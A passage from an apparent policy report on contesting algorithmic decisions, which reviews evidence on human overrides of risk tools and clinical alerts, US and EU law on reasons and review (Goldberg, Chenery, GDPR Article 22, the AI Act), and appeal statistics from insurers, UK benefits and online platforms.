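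The other settings have the same gap. If a doctor follows an alert and cancels the drug, nobody learns whether it would have harmed the patient. If Allegheny staff drop a report, no caseworker visits the family, so nobody learns what a visit would have found.

Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the city's roughly random assignment of judges to cases. Lenient judges released many defendants of the kind that strict judges detained, so the outcomes of those released indicate what would have happened had the others been released too. The researchers extrapolated from these outcomes to estimate the algorithm's failure rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being lenient.

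About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overriding raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm.

### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. A court that monitored override rates would not have identified them. The better judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

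Unrelated events affected the weaker judges too. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows how judges' decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. The weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by as much as about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely moved.

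Asking judges why they override a recommendation could help with the first kind of mistake. If a judge disputed a recommended release because the defendant lived out of state, the court could check how much that matters and tell the judge. It would probably not help with the second kind, because a judge shaken by the previous day's case is unlikely to cite it as a reason.

The Dane County trial seems to contradict these results because it measured something different. Showing the judge the algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions significantly more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, whereas the judge, without seeing its advice, imposed it in 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as an error whenever the defendant would not have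 offended if released without it, and the algorithm made many such errors. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them.

The objection "this defendant is less risky than the score suggests" concerns one case, while "the threshold is too strict" concerns all of them. These are different objections for a contestable system, but an override button records both in the same way.

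### Overrides that fall unequally

Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended unconditional release for almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that recommendation for 43 percent of the white defendants, 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of the Black defendants.

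The report links this gap to judges' tendency to overrate certain risk factors correlated with race. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the defendant had a criminal record or no stable home, although the assessment already counted both. Displaying the arguments might help, because a judge who could see that a past conviction had already lowered the defendant's score would have less reason to count it again.

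Judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants don't seem to have improved public safety much. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that judges who usually followed release recommendations released over three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, with no difference in reoffending. Judges who followed the recommendations more also had smaller racial disparities in detention.

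Overriding doesn't always widen racial or economic gaps. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff were more likely to override high scores for children of one race or for families in richer neighbourhoods.

### How reliance changes with repeated use

People can change how they respond to a system after thousands of recommendations. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found that the override rate at two Boston hospitals rose over a decade, reaching 89.7 percent in 2013. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes an analysis which found that judges in Virginia used a risk tool in sentencing at first but later relied on it less. People can also come to rely on a system too much, which is known as automation bias.

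Most trials would miss such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with them. They split the effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{immediate effect} + \text{habituation effect}$$

The immediate effect is what assistance does for someone who has never had it before. The habituation effect is how much that effect changes once they have had assistance on every earlier decision. If an alert prevents ten errors per thousand orders when doctors first see it but only two after a year, the habituation effect is minus eight. Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, which compares people who lose the assistance with people who never had it. Measuring it would show whether hotline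 staff could still judge a case without the score.

Trials that switch the recommendation on and off from case to case, as in Dane County, can't separate these effects, because a judge who gets no recommendation in one case has already seen many in others and may have changed because of them. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the assistance at different times for different people.

There is no comparable evidence for argument-by-argument designs, since the experiments described earlier were all short. The early signs aren't encouraging, because people in the admissions pilot stopped discussing disagreements after three or four applicants.

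### Time, workload and blame

More detailed objections would take time that many professionals don't have. Doctors at the Alabama hospital overrode 100,418 allergy alerts in a year. Spending one minute explaining each override would have taken them nearly 1,700 hours. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided bail from the file before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A discussion like the one in the admissions experiment, which took almost four minutes per case, would take up most of the hearing.

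*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. The same review describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 percent fewer alerts, after which doctors accepted it more readily.

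In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases.

Fear of blame may distort professionals' objections even when they have enough time. In a natural experiment in Kentucky, the economist Albright found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that adding recommendations changed decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that judges are blamed less for a mistake if they were following a recommendation.

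Public scrutiny can also affect how often judges override recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

Requiring detailed reasons only from people who override the system would strengthen this incentive. A loan officer who followed the recommendation would not have to write anything, while one who rejected it would leave a signed argument that a manager could hold against them if the borrower defaulted. Officers would therefore keep some sound objections to themselves. The bank could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agreed, which would even out the burden a little and show whether the officer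 had read the arguments.

Professionals could also use itemised arguments selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges under pressure from caseloads and public scrutiny invoked risk scores when the scores helped justify punitive decisions. A list of ten arguments would give such a judge more to choose from than a single score does.

A bank or hospital would probably do best to ask for detailed objections only in borderline cases or where the same premise keeps recurring, and to have the stated reason trigger an action. The Harvard practices' software let doctors order follow-up tests from the alert screen. If choosing "will monitor as recommended" had placed the order automatically, doctors would have found it harder to promise monitoring without following through.

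## What administrative and data protection law requires

Doctors, hotline staff and judges have the authority to override a recommendation, but the people they decide about depend on what the law requires the decision-maker to do when they object. US courts have spent decades developing these requirements for officials who stop benefits or refuse permission, and the resulting doctrines are in effect heavily used designs for contestation. European law is newer and addresses automated decisions directly, but it leaves much of the procedure unspecified.

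### A hearing before the payments stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City stopped people's welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible discussed it with them, then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could send in a written statement. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

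Two of the people who sued had quite different objections. Juan DeJesus lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, and he said that he didn't use drugs. Altagracia Guzman risked losing hers for not helping the city to sue her estranged husband, and she said that the policy requiring this did not apply to the facts of her case. He disputed a fact, while she disputed how the city had applied a rule. The Court had both sorts of dispute in mind when it wrote of decisions resting on "incorrect or misleading factual premises or on misapplication of rules". It held that before payments stop, recipients must have:

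- timely notice detailing the reasons
- a chance to present evidence and arguments in person and to question adverse witnesses
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original determination
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on.

The Court found nothing wrong with the city's letters, but it objected to making people reply in writing, because many recipients could not write effectively and because a written statement can't be adapted to what the official seems to think important. A comment box beside each premise has the same weaknesses. By analogy with the rule on impartiality, the model that recommended a refusal should not also judge the objection to it, which is what the models in Kim and Khashabi's tests did.

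*Goldberg* does less to ensure that corrections reach later cases. The official must state reasons but need not write a full opinion, because the Court thought a full opinion would mainly help later courts and guide future decisions, which was not the purpose of this first hearing. In DeJesus's case, the city restored his payments the day after he complained, but nothing in the record indicated that anyone had settled whether he used drugs, so the disputed premise may have stayed in his file.

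Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it did not owe until it held a hearing, and that many of them could never repay the money. The majority acknowledged the expense but thought prompt hearings could limit it.

### How much procedure a decision deserves

The Court gave more weight to cost six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits, and the agency told him it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. He wrote back disputing one description of his medical condition. The agency stopped his benefits anyway, and the Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing beforehand.

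The Court weighed three things: the interest at stake for the person, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of more procedure, and the cost to the government. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. Disability decisions also rested largely on doctors' written reports, so the Court expected witnesses' credibility to matter less. Eldridge could still have a full hearing later.

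The judges put no numbers on these factors, but the comparison is roughly

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of error, $L$ is the harm an error does and $C$ is the cost of the extra procedure in each case. If a wrongful refusal costs a loan applicant \$4,000 and reviewing her objections to single premises costs \$50, the review has to prevent one wrongful refusal in every 80 cases to be worth it.

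Review is easier to justify financially if the bank corrects the underlying rule as well as the individual decision. Suppose each wrongful refusal the review catches also leads the bank to repair a rule that would have wrongly refused 19 later applicants. The review then pays for itself if it catches one error in 1,600 cases. A bank that corrects only the individual decision therefore makes contestation look much more expensive than it needs to be.

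*Mathews* also suggests where disputing single premises is most worthwhile. An employment record rarely needs a discussion, because anyone can check it against the employer's payroll. A judgement that someone's income is "unreliable" is more like the questions of credibility that concerned the Court in *Goldberg*. (Both cases apply the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds the government. A private bank can ignore them, however good they are as designs.)

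### Holding the decision-maker to its stated reasons

*SEC v. Chenery* limits an agency's ability to defend a decision with new arguments when its original ones fail. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while it was being reorganised. The Commission said it was following principles that courts had laid down for people in positions of trust. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would judge the decision only on the grounds the Commission had given at the time, and sent the case back.

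The same rule would help with explanations that a model makes up afterwards. If a bank refused an applicant because of her career break, and she showed that the break was parental leave, the bank could not defend the refusal with a new argument from a language model. Under *Chenery*, a decision is judged on its stated reason, whether or not that was the real one, which gives the decision-maker a motive to state reasons it can defend. The rule doesn't establish that the stated reason was the real one, as a faithful explanation requires.

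The Commission reconsidered the case and ruled against the managers again, this time based on its own experience of such reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. So an agency may adopt a new reason, but it has to do so openly, in a new decision that the person can also challenge. A contestable system could likewise mark any argument added after an objection as new and reopen the case for a reply.

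### When one bad reason doesn't matter

Decisions often rest on several reasons, and a mistake in one may not change the outcome. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to take account of "prejudicial error", so they generally leave a decision in place if the mistake was harmless. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the person challenging the decision normally has to show that the error was harmful.

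This can be hard to show when a person made the decision. Nobody can rerun a caseworker's judgement without the mistaken premise, so the court has to estimate what the caseworker would have done. With an argument graph, a program can delete the false argument and recompute the result. Recomputing the result this way is also consistent with *Chenery*, because it uses only the arguments the bank had already given.

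Testing errors one at a time can go badly wrong, though. Suppose two arguments against a loan each have a strength of 0.7, one argument in favour has 0.6, and the claim that the bank should lend starts at 0.5. Under the DF-QuAD rule the results are:

| Arguments removed | Claim's final strength |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 (refuse) |
| Either attacking argument | 0.45 (refuse) |
| Both attacking arguments | 0.80 (lend) |

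If both attacking arguments are false, each error looks harmless because correcting it alone does not change the outcome. An applicant who disproved them in separate appeals would lose both appeals, unless the bank kept her first correction when it considered the second. The program should therefore remove every argument shown to be false and then recompute once.

Even a harmless error is worth correcting in a shared graph. It made no difference to this applicant because there were other grounds against her, but it could decide the case of the next applicant. Courts use the harmless error rule to decide whether to disturb a single decision. A bank that used it to decide whether to repair its reasoning would leave many false premises in place.

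### When an objection comes too late

Under a doctrine called *issue exhaustion*, courts often refuse to hear an objection that a person could have raised with the agency but didn't. The doctrine sensibly aims to give the agency the first chance to correct its own mistakes and to keep people from saving up objections for a second attempt.

But *Sims v. Apfel* (2000) shows how an interface can make the rule unfair. Juatassa Sims had been refused disability benefits and asked the Social Security Appeals Council to review her case. A lower court later refused to consider two of her objections because she had left them out of that request. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that the agency's form had only three lines for the request and listed an estimated completion time of ten minutes. It also pointed out that the agency was supposed to investigate the case itself rather than wait for the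 two sides to argue it.

Silence is an even weaker sign of agreement on a screen full of arguments. Most people who tried Hippo, the reasoning editor, rarely changed anything unless prompted with a question. A bank that treated every undisputed premise as accepted would be relying on agreement the applicant never gave. It would be fairer to bar late objections only to premises the bank had specifically asked her about.

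In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court also let claimants argue that the judges who heard their benefit cases had not been properly appointed, even though they had not raised this with those judges, who could not have fixed it. A loan officer is in much the same position when an applicant disputes the bank's definition of continuous employment. An organisation could send such objections to whoever controls the rule and not penalise applicants for failing to raise them with the officer.

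Together, exhaustion and *Chenery* somewhat favor the agency. A claimant may have to raise every objection the first time, while an agency can return with a new reason after losing on the old one. A bank designing its own procedure could ask both sides to present all their objections and reasons at the start.

### The right to contest in the GDPR

The most widely quoted statement on challenging AI comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Its AI principles, as quoted by Leofante and colleagues, call for enabling people to challenge an AI system's outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information". The principles are not binding, and since a 2024 revision they have called for plain information about the system's logic only where feasible and useful.

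Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

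Article 22(3) requires human review, but it doesn't describe what contesting involves. European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer should have the power to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about a request, or why it has done nothing. A bank could probably satisfy all this with a letter reporting that a member of staff had looked at the new evidence and upheld the refusal. The text doesn't require the bank to say what was wrong with the evidence.

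Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, also note that the GDPR sets no procedure, and they propose one. They list seven kinds of argument that a person might use, including factual errors, unequal treatment of similar people, and wrongly counting one thing as another, such as treating adult children as dependants. The organisation and the person then take turns:

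1. The organisation states its decision, for example that it should reject the loan.
2. The person denies it, which has the effect of asking why.
3. The organisation gives an argument with premises, each of which the person can deny in the same way.
4. The exchange continues until the arguments rest on evidence such as an identity card, and even that can be disputed if the system misread it.
5. Whoever cannot produce a strong enough reply loses.

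The last step makes this far more demanding than Article 22(3), because a bank that couldn't defend a disputed premise would have to withdraw the refusal. Dignum and colleagues also want the organisation to justify its reasons as well as explain them. "We considered your age" may accurately explain a refusal, but the bank would still have to show that its use of age is lawful, perhaps because the loan would run past the applicant's retirement. Their proposal is a sketch, and a lot depends on who decides which argument is stronger.

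Article 16 of the GDPR does let people challenge single premises. It gives them the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, whether or not a machine made the decision. If the bank's file shows a career break that never happened, the applicant can insist on a correction. Leofante and colleagues called this complaint trivial, but it is the one she has the clearest right to make under the GDPR. It is much less clear that she could use Article 16 against a judgement such as "unreliable income", let alone against a lending rule.

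### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

Lenders often get their scores from another company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and the lenders made the decisions.

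The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the judgment closed a gap. Without it, applicants could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, because it had supposedly decided nothing, and the lender generally couldn't have given a useful one, because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also treated Article 22(1) as a ban in principle. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that people therefore don't have to invoke it to be protected.

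The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a member of staff click "confirm". But if a loan officer really considers the case and the score is only one factor, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses her Article 22(3) right to contest it. This gives lenders a strange incentive to add real human review. A court would need evidence of how strongly the officer relied on the score. An obvious place to start is how often officers depart from it, but this is ambiguous, since they might follow a score closely just because it is usually right.

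### Dun & Bradstreet and the explanation that didn't match

Just over a year later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm's commentary, the result the agency disclosed to her also did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

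The CJEU held that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The word "actually" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, since a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough. The CJEU linked this requirement to Article 22(3), because the customer needed the explanation to express her view and contest the decision.

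The agency did not have to hand over its algorithm, which the CJEU thought would be neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the agency might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that counterfactual explanations like this generally can't show that the mistake is in the applicant's own case. Such an explanation might therefore satisfy the court without giving her much to argue with. A list of the rules and premises applied to her would serve the CJEU's stated purpose better.

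Trade secrets can still limit what she sees. If the agency claims that some of the information is protected, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may have. She may therefore have to contest reasons she hasn't been allowed to read.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, then dropped the rewrite. The Council was still working on a second compromise text in April 2026. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the data protection part of the package had fallen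 well behind the AI part.

### The AI Act: a stop button and an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Two of its articles are relevant to contesting AI recommendations, but neither gives anyone a right to have an objection answered.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system rather than the people it affects. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, a provider has to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". These powers all apply to the output as a whole. A system that gave a loan officer a score, a manual and an override button could comply without revealing any arguments for the score. The article's strictest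 check, for certain systems that identify people from a distance, requires two people to confirm the result separately but doesn't require them to confirm the arguments behind it.

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system if they consider that a decision based on the system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a human has the final say, so a loan applicant would still have it if a conscientious loan officer decided the case. Article 86 does not give the applicant a right to a review or require the organisation to reply if the applicant finds a mistake.

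In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, treats the explanation as a first step and proposes that consumers who learn of a possible breach should then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that other rights determine what an explanation must contain: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." By that argument, an explanation under Article 86 could contain little, because the main right it serves within the Act is the right to complain about breaches of the Act. An authority might penalise the bank for poor oversight and leave the applicant's refusal in place. BEUC warns that without clear guidance the right to explanation could become "a purely formal obligation".

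The timetable weakens both articles. In July 2026, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules had been due to start in August 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

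Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, since it is not among the postponed parts listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

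### The United Kingdom after 2025

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without needing a contract, a law or explicit consent. The tighter restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

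In exchange, the safeguards apply more widely. Whenever a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. As in the EU, the text doesn't specify what the organisation must do with the representations.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This is useful, because a person who approves every recommendation without reading it should not count. But banks still have an incentive to add a reviewer, since a bank that can show meaningful involvement avoids the duty to let applicants contest decisions. The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful, and they could sensibly ask for evidence that reviewers change wrong decisions more often than right ones.

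### Do procedural rights help, or make bad systems respectable?

Legal scholars disagree about whether rights like these are worth having. Danielle Citron made an influential case for them in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron described how programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorised. An ordinary hearing might never uncover such a rule, since the official would see only the computer's answer. Citron therefore proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on an automated result.

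In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the US should create an individual right to contest AI decisions. They classify such rights by whether the law spells out the steps of a challenge, and whether it sets a standard for which challenges should succeed or only provides a procedure. Article 22(3) of the GDPR leaves the steps vague and sets no such standard, which helps explain why companies can comply with it in such different ways.

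In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make things worse, because they let governments feel justified in using flawed algorithms and blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

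The evidence on overrides mostly supports Green's first point, since most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. But those judges were searching for errors in other people's cases. An applicant who knows that her career break was parental leave doesn't have to search, so defenders of a right to contest can fairly reply that Green's evidence doesn't cover people like her.

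Green's side can reasonably answer that her objection still goes to a reviewer who is as prone to automation bias as anyone and works for an organisation that may prefer not to reverse its decisions. A right to contest could also shield a company from criticism of its model, as human oversight can, because the company can point to its appeals form. Citron's requirement that officials explain their reliance on the computer would partly remedy this by producing a written reason that a court could examine, although the doctors in Riyadh showed how little people may write when a system requires reasons.

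Kaminski and Urban want individual contestation in addition to audits and other controls on whole systems, so the two sides are less opposed than they may seem. An audit could have found Colorado's 900 wrong rules without waiting for 900 people to complain, but it would be less likely to reveal why one woman took a year off work. The two sides disagree more about what should come first. Green seems right that an organisation should have to show that its oversight works before relying on it. Article 14 may leave room for this, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check, including by testing empirically whether the oversight works. A bank could test its reviewers with sound and unsound objections, just as researchers could test a model.

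### Whether any law requires an answer to each premise

None of the US doctrines, EU provisions or UK changes above requires a decision-maker to let people dispute each premise separately and to answer every objection. A few other laws come closer, each in a limited area.

The closest legal equivalent for contesting facts is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. A consumer can dispute any item in a credit file, and the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. If it finds that the item is wrong or cannot verify it, it must correct or delete it. The burden of proof therefore falls on those defending the item, which is where Dignum and colleagues would put it. But the consumer can dispute only the information, not the weight a lender gives it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, but not to respond to an applicant who disputes those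 reasons.

US law demands more for rules that apply to everyone. When a federal agency proposes a regulation, anyone can usually comment, and courts expect the agency to respond to significant objections. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution plan covering many states, largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not addressed whether the plan would still make sense if some of them dropped out. This duty to answer specific objections to the reasoning behind a general rule applies to agencies writing regulations, not to banks configuring models, and agencies may ignore comments that would make no difference.

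The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects people who work through apps, such as taxi drivers and food couriers. A worker can ask the platform to review certain automated decisions, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system. The directive is the only one of these laws that expressly links an individual's successful challenge to fixing the automated system.

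| Law | Reasons | Human review | Answer to specific objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* (US welfare) | Before the hearing and with the decision | Yes, by an impartial official | Not separately, but the official must give reasons and evidence |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22(3) | On request | Yes, if solely automated | Right to contest, form of reply not specified |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision | Yes, if solely automated | Right to contest, form of reply not specified |
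| AI Act, Article 14 | None for the affected person | Overseers must be able to override | None |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request | None | None |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | File contents on request | Investigation | Yes, for disputed facts in the file |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes, on request | Substantiated written reply to the request |

An argument graph could help an organisation meet several of these duties, because it records the reasons when the decision is made and shows which ones affected the outcome. But a European bank can comply with much less. Our applicant can make the bank correct a wrong date in her file and, if no human really made the decision, have someone review her case. The bank doesn't have to explain why parental leave should count against her.

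## What happens when affected people object

Where people have a right to object, official statistics often record how many use it and how many succeed. They cover appeals against whole decisions and don't record which premise someone disputed, but they include millions of real cases. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether people consider a decision fairer when they can object to it. Perceived fairness is a separate measure from the success rate, because a procedure can make people feel heard without correcting anything.

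### Appeals against insurers, benefit offices and platforms

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the standard US public health insurance for older and disabled people. They usually require approval before expensive treatments such as chemotherapy, and in 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that only 11.5 percent of these refusals were appealed. Insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7 percent of the appeals, which makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9 percent of all refusals.

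A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer judged the request badly. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. If insurers had to record which premise each appeal disputed, anyone could tell missing paperwork from bad medical judgement. The figures also don't show how many refusals were automated, although some insurers use AI to review requests.

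Officials decide claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a UK disability benefit, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. For every 1,000 decisions:

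- claimants asked DWP to reconsider about 200, and it changed about 30
- claimants took about 70 to the tribunal, and DWP gave way on about 13 of them before the hearing
- the tribunal overturned about 30.

The tribunal overturned 3 percent of all the decisions, a small share partly because 54 percent of the decisions had awarded the benefit. It overturned 65 percent of the cases it heard, and *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 67 percent for April to June 2026.

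DWP changed only 16 percent of the decisions it reconsidered. The tribunal sees only the people who persisted and can question them in person, so the gap between its rate and DWP's doesn't prove that DWP's reviewers were careless. But at least half of the people who completed a reconsideration got no change and had not appealed, and nobody knows how many of them would have won.

DWP's reviews changed awards more often when its staff asked more questions. In 2019, DWP began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect further evidence. The share of all PIP reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent that January to 39 percent in December. Other things may also have changed that year, and the share has since fallen to 26 percent, but the rise suggests that specific questions help in these reviews, as they did for users of Hippo.

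Online platforms receive far more objections. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can complain to a platform that removes their post or suspends their account, and can also take the dispute to an independent body outside the courts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed to them under the DSA. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tabulates the platforms' official reports, gives a reversal rate of 39.1 percent for the second half of 2025. The rate ranges from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN, but companies count complaints differently. For the same reason, there is no reliable figure for the share of all moderation decisions that users appeal.

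Many of these decisions are automated. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and that its automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review. The share was 94.1 percent in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

Very few users take a dispute to an independent body after a platform rejects their complaint. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 rejected complaints. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of them.

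Some of the rulings behind that rate probably had little to do with the merits, so it is less damning than it looks. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts over 7,000 "default decisions", which the bodies made without seeing the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of the largest of these bodies, reports that platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. A user can therefore win by default even if the suspension was justified, though the ruling doesn't bind the platform. These default decisions resemble ritual review, except that they favour the person who objects.

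When the same body did review platforms' decisions, it often disagreed with them. Euronews (2026) reports that it overturned 70 percent of 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | UK PIP, decisions from 2021–2025 | EU platforms, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share appealed | 11.5% of refusals | 20% of decisions reconsidered, 7% appealed | No reliable figure |
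| Changed by the original organisation | 81% | 16% | 39% |
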